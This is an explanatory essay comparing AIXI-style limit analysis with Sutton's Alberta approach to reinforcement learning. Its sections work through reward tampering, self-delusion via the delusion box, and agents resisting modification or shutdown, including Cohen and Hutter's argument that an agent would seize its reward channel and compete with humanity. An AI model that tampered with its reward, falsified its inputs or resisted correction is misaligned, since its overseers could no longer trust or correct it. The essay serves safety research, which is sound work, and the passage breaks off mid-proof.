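# Idealized optimal agents and bounded learning agents as two ways of seeing AI risk

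## Two ways of studying reward-driven agents, and the claim to be tested

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical reward over time. Two research traditions within the field aim at general intelligence. One works with AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s. AIXI learns and plans optimally, but no computer could run it. The other tradition developed around Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta. Its researchers build learning agents of limited power and test them in small experiments.

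Researchers in the two traditions have tended to view the risks of advanced AI differently, and one explanation is the difference in their methods. Anyone who reasons about a perfect reward-maximizer soon sees that it might seize control of its reward signal, feed itself false observations or resist shutdown. On this account, small experiments rarely produce such behavior, so researchers who learned the field through them had less reason to worry about it.

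### The reinforcement learning loop

Both traditions describe an agent by the same loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, sends back an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action given what it has observed. The return is the total of the rewards still to come, and learning consists of changing the policy so that the expected return rises. Where a task has no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the total finite:

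$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Sutton and Barto (2018) give a small example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

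The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1, a search on a high battery runs it down to low half the time, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. On a low battery, searching then has an expected immediate reward of ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, compared with 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging. An agent with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward, waits. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to recharge when low and search when high. Starting from a low battery, that policy has an expected return of about 12.4, compared with 10 for waiting forever. The recharging follows from the rewards and the way the battery behaves, without anyone programming it in.

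The boundary between agent and environment is a modeling choice. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent. They also put the computation of the reward outside, even when it happens within the robot's body, because the reward defines the agent's task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This convention is harmless on paper, but in a real office the can counter is a device that the robot's gripper might reach, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about what follows from that.

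### AIXI

Hutter wanted to know what the best possible policy would be for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and has no limit on computation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the answer in one line, where $a_k$ is the action at step $k$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

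The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might describe the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and the agent's actions, it produces a string of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum includes every program whose output matches what the agent has seen, and the agent learns only by eliminating programs at their first mismatch. A program $q$ is $\ell(q)$ bits long and has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

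The square bracket holds the total reward from now until step $m$, the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums to its left represent planning. For each possible action, AIXI averages over everything the environment might send back, assumes the best action at the next step, averages again, and so on to the end. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because the expected total already includes any later reward that an experiment is likely to bring.

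As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple environments weighted most. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

No machine can carry out AIXI's calculation. *Computable Variants of AIXI* (2018) lists three obstacles: some candidate programs loop forever, the number of candidates is infinite, and the arithmetic uses real numbers. A reduced version called AIXI*tl* limits the programs' running time and length, which makes it computable but still far too slow to use. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. But *On the Computability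 of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not limit-computable in general, although a version is limit-computable if it accepts an expected reward within a small margin ε of the best one.

Limit analysis is the study of what an agent would do if it learned and planned optimally, even though such an agent cannot run. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) opens with the question of how one would solve artificial intelligence given infinite computation. The Alignment Forum entry *unbounded analysis* contains the usual defense of this approach, which is that a person who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess similarly described perfect play by exhaustive search, decades before machines played well.

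The AIXI tradition has also included experiments. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### The Alberta style

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out a program for the following five to ten years. They describe AI as the problem of earning as much reward as possible with limited computation while the agent continues to sense and act. Hutter's formula removes the limit on computation, but they treat that limit as a large part of the subject. The world is vastly more complex than the agent, and the agent never has enough computing power, however cheap computing becomes. Even planning takes time, so an agent must sometimes settle for a worse action in order to act quickly.

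In this work, the agent also learns only from ordinary experience, meaning its own stream of observations, actions and rewards, with no prepared training set or human labels. Every time step is alike, with no training phase after which learning stops, so the agent has to keep adapting as the world changes. Researchers call this continual learning.

The strategy is to take each issue in the simplest setting where it arises and deal with it fully there before moving on. The plan has twelve steps, and the opening one shows the style well. A linear predictor receives a list of numerical inputs and has to match a target that is a weighted sum of them plus noise, where the true weights drift slowly. After each example the predictor corrects each of its own weights by

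$$w^i_{t+1} = w^i_t + \alpha^i_t\,(y^*_t - y_t)\,\tilde{x}^i_t$$

where $y^*_t - y_t$ is the error and $\tilde{x}^i_t$ is the normalized input. The research question is how an algorithm can set a separate step size $\alpha^i_t$ for every weight, with no expert to tune it. It looks like a tiny question, but *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, cites a 2024 finding that two of the most common optimizers, RMSProp and Adam, were unsuitable for adapting step sizes even in a simple continual problem.

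Later steps cover choices among a few options with unknown payoffs, then small unending tasks such as foraging. The eleventh step is Oak, a design for an agent that invents its own subtasks and discards those that prove useless for planning. The twelfth and last step is a demonstration that an agent built along these lines can help a second agent make faster and better decisions. None of the twelve step titles concerns where the reward comes from or whether the agent could interfere with it. This is weak evidence about what the three men believed, since a plan for learning algorithms need not cover everything. They briefly address consequences, writing that every powerful technology can be abused but that they are convinced more complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world".

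Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that DeepMind had since closed its Alberta office, which the three had co-founded in 2017, and that Sutton intended to carry out the plan through a non-profit called OpenMind Research.

The Alberta researchers worried less about AI risk, but Sutton's public statements suggest this was not because they thought powerful AI was far off. Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific advisor, reported in *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) that he told an audience that understanding intelligence "may soon be within reach". The two traditions share this ambition and the agent-environment loop, but they differ in direction. Hutter describes most AI research as bottom-up, moving back and forth between theory and toy problems, and his own as top-down, starting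 from a complete definition of intelligence and working toward systems that could be built.

### Gaming, tampering, self-delusion and shutdown avoidance

One example of a reward-driven agent is a robot that cleans a private house. A sensor weighs the dust that enters the robot's bin, a camera checks the floor, a program turns both readings into a reward, and the owner can correct the reward from a phone. The reward process consists of all of these, including the owner.

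In reward gaming, the robot might tip its bin out on the carpet and vacuum up the same dust again. The sensor weighs the dust and the program adds up the weights as designed, but the designer chose to reward the wrong thing. In reward tampering, the robot might get into the program over the home network and set the reward to its maximum, so that the reward no longer measures anything about dust.

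Self-delusion is the form of tampering in which the agent falsifies its own observations. For example, the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its camera, and the unaltered program gives reward based on what the camera shows. The standard model of this is the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction within tampering, between interfering with the reward function and interfering with the information it receives.

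A robot can avoid shutdown without interfering with its reward process. It can't collect dust while it is off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to keep its owner away from the switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) classes self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that serves almost any final goal. But the categories can overlap. If the owner tries to install an update that stops the trick with the carpet and the robot refuses the connection, the robot is resisting modification. It is also preventing the correction of its reward function, which Everitt and his co-authors count as tampering.

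Usage in the literature is looser than this. "Wireheading" is an older name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal, and "reward hacking" often covers unintended reward from any cause. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading as separate categories of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides the field into flawed reward signals and badly constrained environments, and describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. Real cases can also be hard to classify. Everitt and his co-authors describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent that used it would first exploit the game and then write its own score.

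The distinction between gaming and tampering is the most important one for the argument that follows, because the two need different conditions. Gaming needs only a badly chosen reward, so it can occur in even the smallest simulation. Sutton and Barto warn in their textbook that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. Tampering needs a reward process that the agent's actions can change. In a typical gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which the agent moves, the code that computes the reward runs outside the simulation, and no sequence of moves can change it. A hundred cases of gaming in such worlds would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the same agents would tamper if they could.

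### The claim in three parts

The explanation sketched at the start contains three claims, and they can fail separately.

One claim is that studying agents in the limit of optimal planning forced researchers to notice tampering, self-delusion and shutdown avoidance. An optimal planner finds the strategy with the most reward, so if tampering is possible and yields more reward than the task, it tampers. The theorist then has to accept the result or change the definition of the agent. Proofs about optimal agents are direct evidence for or against this claim. So are the dates of written work, because "forced" would be too strong if people who never reasoned about the limit had described the same failures earlier. Yudkowsky (2015), in an encyclopedia entry on AIXI, names seizing control of a reward signal as one of the problems the agent illustrates.

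Hutter's 2012 paper provides less clear evidence. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society and asks whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward, whether self-preservation has to be innate, and whether it would take "drugs", by which he means hacking its reward system. He guesses "likely no" on drugs, because an early death would reduce its long-run reward, though he refers readers to newer work on the question. He raises these questions after giving AIXI a body. The formula itself keeps agent and environment separate, with only signals passing between them, and theorists had to extend it to study agents that can modify themselves or their observations. The questions may therefore arise partly from placing the agent inside its world rather than from removing the limits on its computation.

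The claim about practice is that small-scale experiments rarely showed these failures. The natural evidence is failures found by chance in work that was not looking for them, but a small number of such reports is hard to interpret. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out that most known cases of specification gaming were observed after the fact. Failures that nobody noticed or thought worth publishing are missing from the record. Tampering might also be absent because the agents were too weak, which is what Everitt and his co-authors thought of most agents in 2021, or because the experiments gave them nothing to tamper with. Tests that deliberately put the reward process within the agent's reach can distinguish these two explanations. Results on gaming and tampering need to be counted separately, as in *Assessing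 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which rates the studies of each individually.

The remaining claim is that this difference in what researchers saw helps explain why the AIXI tradition produced safety researchers and the Alberta tradition did not. The evidence is researchers' careers and their own statements, and it is weaker than the evidence for the other two claims. The groups are small, and supervisors, employers and friends shape careers as much as methods do. People already worried about superintelligence may also have been drawn to a theory of it, rather than becoming worried by studying it. Whether the Alberta tradition produced no safety researchers also needs checking. This claim depends on the other two, because a difference in what researchers saw can't explain anything if it didn't exist. But the other two could be true even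 if this one is false. Limit analysis could have exposed failures that small experiments missed, while the two groups diverged for another reason, such as different views of what a reward is.

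## Optimal agents that can alter their own inputs or rewards

Hutter doubted that AIXI would take "drugs", because they would shorten its life and so reduce its long-run reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether optimal agents would take a drug that did not harm them in this way. In their analysis, agents that seek reward, pursue a fixed goal, or try to predict well all take it, and only an agent that seeks knowledge refuses.

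### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, then at research institutes in Switzerland and France, split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, where actions have their ordinary effects. It sends out an observation at every step. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, which can replace that observation with a different one. If the inner environment sends $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives

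$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes the function $d_t$. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an action for the inner environment. At the start, the box runs a program that passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program, so it cannot react to it. For the cleaning robot described earlier, the house is the inner environment, and writing $d_t$ amounts to choosing which photograph to tape over the camera.

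AIXI's formula needs no change to include a delusion box, because AIXI already weighs every computable environment, including those that contain one. Ring and Orseau, however, put the box there by hand. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts and has to learn this from experience, as it learns everything else.

Ring and Orseau use the delusion box as an abstraction of an agent reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They also mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that it can drive in circles. They treat both as unwanted shortcuts, but the robot is gaming its reward, which the delusion box does not describe.

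They then compare four agents. All four pick the action with the highest expected total of future utility, but differ in what counts as utility and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What earns utility | How it weighs the future | Uses the box? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that comes with each observation | A fixed number of coming steps count equally | Yes |
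| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy the goal, once | Each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | A fixed number of coming steps count equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Only what it will know at one fixed distance ahead counts | Not consistently |

No computer could run any of these agents. Ring and Orseau explain in a footnote that they use them because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, a guarantee that is "quite useful when discussing the theoretical limits of computable agents". If a real program ignored the box, an observer could not tell whether it had no reason to use the box or had simply failed to find it. Using an optimal agent rules out the second explanation.

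### The bound for the reward-seeking agent

Since the reward is part of the observation, this agent can program the box to overwrite the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

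If the agent tries the box, then with probability $P$ the box exists and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, the attempt might earn nothing, so Ring and Orseau count only the first case, which makes trying worth at least $P$.

Suppose instead that it behaves honestly. With probability $P$ there is a box that it is not using, and it earns $r$. In the remaining cases there is no box, and here they grant honest behavior the best imaginable result, a reward of 1. Honesty is therefore worth at most

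$$P\,r + (1-P) = 1 - P(1-r)$$

The agent must prefer the box once the lower estimate for trying it passes the upper estimate for honesty, which happens when

$$P > 1 - P(1-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

| Expected reward without the box, $r$ | Probability of a box at which the agent must use it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that earns no reward honestly needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure, while one that already earns 0.9 has little to gain and may wait until it is 91% sure. The threshold approaches certainty as the honest reward $r$ approaches 1.

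The bound is only an upper limit, and the agent may well give in sooner, because both estimates favor honesty. If the agent expects the same reward $r$ whether or not a box exists, honesty is worth $r$, and the threshold falls to $P > r$. At $r = 0.5$, the threshold is one half instead of two thirds. If the agent also loses no reward by writing a program for a box that isn't there, any probability above zero is enough.

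Ring and Orseau compare this behavior with human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world, since it falsifies only the reward. Hutter's reason for doubt therefore doesn't apply to the box by itself. In the second half of their paper, however, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and the same agent comes to act as if its only aim were survival. They add that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, would not prevent use of the box, because using it is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

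### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Giving an agent a built-in goal instead of a reward doesn't remove the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has such a goal, but whether it counts as reached depends only on the agent's observations. Suppose the quickest honest route takes 10 steps, while a string of 3 false observations from the box would also count as reaching the goal. If each step of delay halves the value, the honest route is worth $2^{-10}$ and the false one is worth $2^{-3}$, provided the box exists. The agent must then use the box once $P$, the probability it assigns to the box existing, exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or just under 0.8%.

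The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes when it predicts the real world. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of candidate environments, so an agent needs about $-\log_2 \rho$ mistakes to settle on an environment whose initial weight was $\rho$. If the true environment started with a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 mistakes. But the agent doesn't need to know which environment it is in to use a delusion box, and all the environments with a box together weigh more than any single one of them. If their combined weight was one in eight, about 3 mistakes are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them. It then programs the box to print zeros, predicts zeros, and makes no more mistakes.

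Unlike the reward-seeking agent, these two agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this resembles human addiction more closely.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, which makes it almost the opposite of the predictor. Every environment with a box would deliver the same stream of zeros from it, so the zeros cannot help the agent decide which of those environments it is in. To find out, it has to let the inner environment's signals through. It might still try the box once or twice to learn whether it exists, which may be why Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box "consistently".

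They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, which goes well beyond the result. The agent resists the box because it seeks knowledge of the whole environment, but its utility function does not include what anyone wants done there. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would not value a clean floor, though it might seek to learn what happens to the floor.

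### What the arguments leave unproved

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs where they could supply them. For the reward-seeking agent, this informality matters fairly little once the agent believes strongly enough in the box, because the conclusion then follows by arithmetic. But they don't show how the agent comes to believe this. They assume that it has already explored its environment and that $P$ is as high as the argument needs. An optimal agent won't necessarily explore that much. Earlier work by Orseau on AIXI used a proof technique which shows that, in some environments, such an agent eventually gives up an action for good. An agent that stopped experimenting with the box too early might never learn what the box could do, and a theorem would have to state when this happens.

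Idealization is a bigger problem for the knowledge-seeking agent. The statement about it concerns a version that already has full knowledge of its environment, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning version to act similarly. Their discussion then describes the learning version as the only one of the four agents that avoids constant use of the box, which is their most hopeful result but has the least support.

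### A magic box and a camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give an account of how an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes would come to believe that it can interfere with its reward. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explained the idea to general readers with the following thought experiment.

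In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number from the camera as its reward. The thought experiment assumes that the number on the box is always right, so the agent has no flawed measure to exploit. Any failure must therefore arise between the box and the agent.

As the agent learns what brings reward, its experience equally supports the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees, because the two numbers have always matched. But the agent can separate them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. When it does, its reward matches the number on the paper. This rules out the box hypothesis, and the agent turns to maximizing the number the camera sees.

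No evidence the designers supply can count against the camera hypothesis, because the reward is whatever number reaches the agent through the camera. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. A large reward was meant to indicate that something in the world was satisfactory, but the agent can always suppose that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward.

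One countermeasure is to cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen considered this in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The correction has to reach the agent somehow, for instance when someone presses a button. The rival hypothesis then becomes that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, and this fits the new data as well as the original version fitted the old data. Each such exception makes the hypothesis a little more complicated, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate whether enough exceptions could stop an agent from considering it at all.

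### The assumptions, and the one that critics reject

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the same interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
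4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to reach the camera hypothesis and want to act on it. Adding the other two leads to catastrophe. There is always some chance that an asteroid or a person will damage the camera, and the agent gains by reducing that chance, even from one in a million to one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would therefore compete with humanity for all usable energy, and that people could not survive if it won. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible can still accept that the agent has a reason to tamper.

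In the interview, though, Cohen doubted that weaker agents would tamper visibly, because people would switch them off and the lost reward would make tampering a poor choice. If he is right, an agent that can foresee being switched off but cannot prevent it will behave well, and its good behavior is little evidence of what it would do with more power.

The assumptions about planning and about tests that give up little reward depend heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives the camera hypothesis one chance in a thousand, that running the test gives up one unit of reward, and that controlling the camera would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 at every later step. The test is worth running if the agent has more than 2,000 steps to go. At one chance in a billion, it would need more than two billion steps. In Cohen's own example of a test not worth running,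 the odds are a billion to one and the agent cares only about its next five rewards.

The assumption about bias can fail in chess. For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is a very simple hypothesis. The rival hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates the game, and some way of interfering with that computer. AIXI's weighting would give such a long hypothesis practically no weight, and Cohen expects that a rational agent would never spend time on it. But an agent that works in the physical world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its ordinary tasks, and adding the hypothesis that reward comes through one of them makes that model only slightly longer.

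Critics of the argument mostly attack something the list takes for granted, that the agent seeks reward. Cohen's interviewers raised this objection with him, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On that view, training uses reward to select among agents, much as a breeder selects among dogs. The resulting dogs are good at the task but need not know about the breeder or want to please him. Such a critic can accept the first assumption, just as a person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. The critic rejects the second assumption as the argument uses it, because the agent may plan rationally for something other than reward, and then it gains nothing by testing where the reward comes from.

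Cohen replied by asking whether a system could really obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. He also described an agent that moves through a series of unfamiliar video games. In each game it must first use the score to work out what it is supposed to achieve. Such an agent treats certain observations as information about its goal, whatever they are called, and it can interfere with those observations. For a narrowly trained system, Cohen sees no real difference between saying that it just wants to win at chess and saying that it believes reward comes from winning. Both describe an agent with an enormous bias toward the intended goal, so he thinks the dispute is again about the third assumption.

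The video-game reply is convincing for agents that keep learning their task from a reward signal while they work. It is less convincing for a system that finished learning before release and receives no reward in use. The continual learners of the Alberta Plan fit Cohen's description rather well.

### Weakening the agent, or changing what it maximizes

Cohen and Hutter ask other researchers to design advanced agents that violate their assumptions. Cohen and colleagues review five existing approaches and explain what worries them about each:

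- myopia, in which the agent cares only about the near future;
- imitation learning, in which it copies human behavior;
- quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the very best action;
- risk aversion;
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers what people want from what they do.

Myopia removes an agent's reason to seize power over the long term, but the agent would still have reason to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the box provides reward immediately.

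A related approach lets the agent seek reward but penalizes it for straying from a trusted way of behaving. Cohen et al. (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this safeguard becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the trusted behavior is a prediction of what a trustworthy agent would do. Their proof again uses algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind AIXI. Present systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but Cohen et al. trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result plausibly matters in practice. They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do."

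The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed a more basic change in 2012. His model-based utility functions assign value to the state of the world as the agent's own model represents it. A cleaning robot with such a function would estimate how much dust is on the floor and prefer futures with less. If it considers taping a photograph over its camera, its model predicts that the floor will be as dusty as before, so the plan scores badly. The robot doesn't use a reward signal in this calculation, so it gains nothing by falsifying one. The goal-seeking agent with the delusion box also had a built-in goal, but that goal was about its observations rather than the world behind them. Everitt and colleagues later classed the delusion box as "RF-input tampering", meaning interference with the information fed into a reward function, and credited Hibbard with this remedy.

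Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept that such agents have no incentive to delude themselves, but they see a serious drawback in that someone has to write the utility function. This is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder if the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states its designers can't interpret. Defining the function over the world's state also doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave its sensors alone. The sensors are part of the world, and a badly written function might assign high value to the state in which a sensor is stuck at its maximum.

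### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward, which lets a designer control an agent by rating the results. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximize that function.

In their model a judge looks at the state of the world, $s$, and issues an honest reward. The agent sees that reward only after it has passed through a delusion function, which is part of $s$ and which the agent's actions can change. The agent holds two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will see reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(u)$ is its probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and from this it can work out $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that an honest judge would give $r$ in state $s$. The value of an action $a$ is the utility the agent expects to assign to the result after seeing the reward:

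$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_C[\,u(s) \mid s, r\,]$$

The last factor is the average utility of $s$ over the candidate functions, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns it after seeing $r$.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further changes, this agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward-maximizer. Because it believes whatever its sensor reports, it can tamper with the sensor and then conclude from the high reading that the state is good.

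Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a game of chess in which the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1. Only the mistaken function can explain a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values losing at 1. It has manipulated its evidence to support a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter warn that inverse reinforcement learning is vulnerable to the same manipulation.

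Their solution is a restriction on actions. The agent may take an action only if $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ agree in every state that might follow. With the sensor stuck at 1, the agent is certain to see a 1 after losing, although it thinks an honest judge would give a 1 with probability only 1/3. The two beliefs disagree, so the restriction excludes the action. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering, since the agent's own beliefs expose them. For the actions that remain, the reward cancels out of the formula:

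$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

In the chess example, an honest loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot plan to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a refrigerator, where seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

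They also programmed a toy version with 20 states, each a combination of one of five conditions of the world and one of four delusion functions. The ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a state in which the delusion function reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose among the permitted actions, and under most settings those led only to states without delusion. This confirms that the algebra works as intended in a program. But both agents could select states directly, so the test is little evidence about whether a learning system would discover tampering.

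The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It shows that the agent has no incentive to delude itself, but the agent could still do so by accident, or someone else could tamper with its sensors. The most important limit is the assumption that the two sets of beliefs agree wherever there is no delusion. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build a general agent for which this holds, but they suggest starting from a few states that the designer knows to be free of delusion and calculating $C$ from those. Two such states were enough in the toy version, which had ten candidate utility functions. They named extending the result to many steps, for an agent that keeps acting and learning, as the natural next task. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it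 over a single life, and they found new problems.

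## Optimal agents that can be modified or switched off

AIXI is assumed to compute its actions outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage its program. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that such an agent can still foresee death from an anvil falling on its robot body, since it would lose its sensors and limbs and, with them, all further reward. But it cannot represent a change to its own mind. Orseau thought the standard framework was safe to use only while one treats the skull as unbreakable and the brain as immune to drugs, heat and age. A program is easier to alter than a brain, and he expected future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to modify them.

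He added that roboticists were well aware that the real world doesn't separate mind from environment, but that he knew of no theory of this before his and Ring's.

### Code that the environment can read and write

Orseau and Ring began the study of optimal agents that can be modified in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), the companion to their paper on the delusion box. At each step, their agent chooses both an ordinary action and the program that will choose its next action. The environment can read this program but cannot change it. The agent can therefore turn itself into something that no longer maximizes its utility, and Ring and Orseau say this possibility introduced mortality into the theory.

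The best-known example from this work is the Simpleton Gambit, which the essay *Universal agents and utility functions* calls a "Faustian deal". The environment offers the agent the highest possible utility if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that can only take one default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility maximizer accepts because no other option gives it as much utility. Suppose the agent expects 0.7 per step over the next 100 steps if it stays as it is, while a simpleton would get 1 per step. Accepting would then give it a total of 100, compared with 70 for refusing. If the offer might be false, and a deceived simpleton gets nothing and can't change back, the agent should accept only when it is more than 70% sure the offer is real.

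In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can both read and write the agent's code. The code sits in the inner environment, the ordinary world behind the delusion box, but an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. The agent is therefore only partly embedded and has no limit on computation. Each action now consists of a program for the box, an action for the inner environment, and a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment then returns the code that will run, which may differ from the proposal. In this model, the agent dies when it loses its original code in this way, even for one step, whether an operator switched it off or reprogrammed it.

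### When seeking reward amounts to survival

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent. The survival agent's utility is 1 at every step when its code is still the original code, and 0 at every other step. They argue that the two agents behave identically in a special case with three conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run, the original agent and a simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same action, always asks to remain a simpleton, and always sets the delusion box to output 0.
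- The agent can falsify its reward without losing sight of the world, because the true observation, including the true reward, still reaches it alongside the false one.
- The agent already knows its environment and plans optimally.

Let $c_0$ be the original code, and let $c_{t-1}$ be the code that runs just before the reward $r_t$ arrives. The argument has four steps.

1. Both agents look the same number of steps ahead, so they will choose the same actions if their utilities agree at every step. The reward-seeker's utility is $r_t$. It is therefore enough to show that $r_t = 1$ exactly when $c_{t-1} = c_0$.
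2. Suppose the original code is running. It can set the box to output a reward of 1, whatever happens outside. Any lower reward would mean that the agent had failed to take the best action, and an optimal agent never does that. So $c_{t-1} = c_0$ implies $r_t = 1$.
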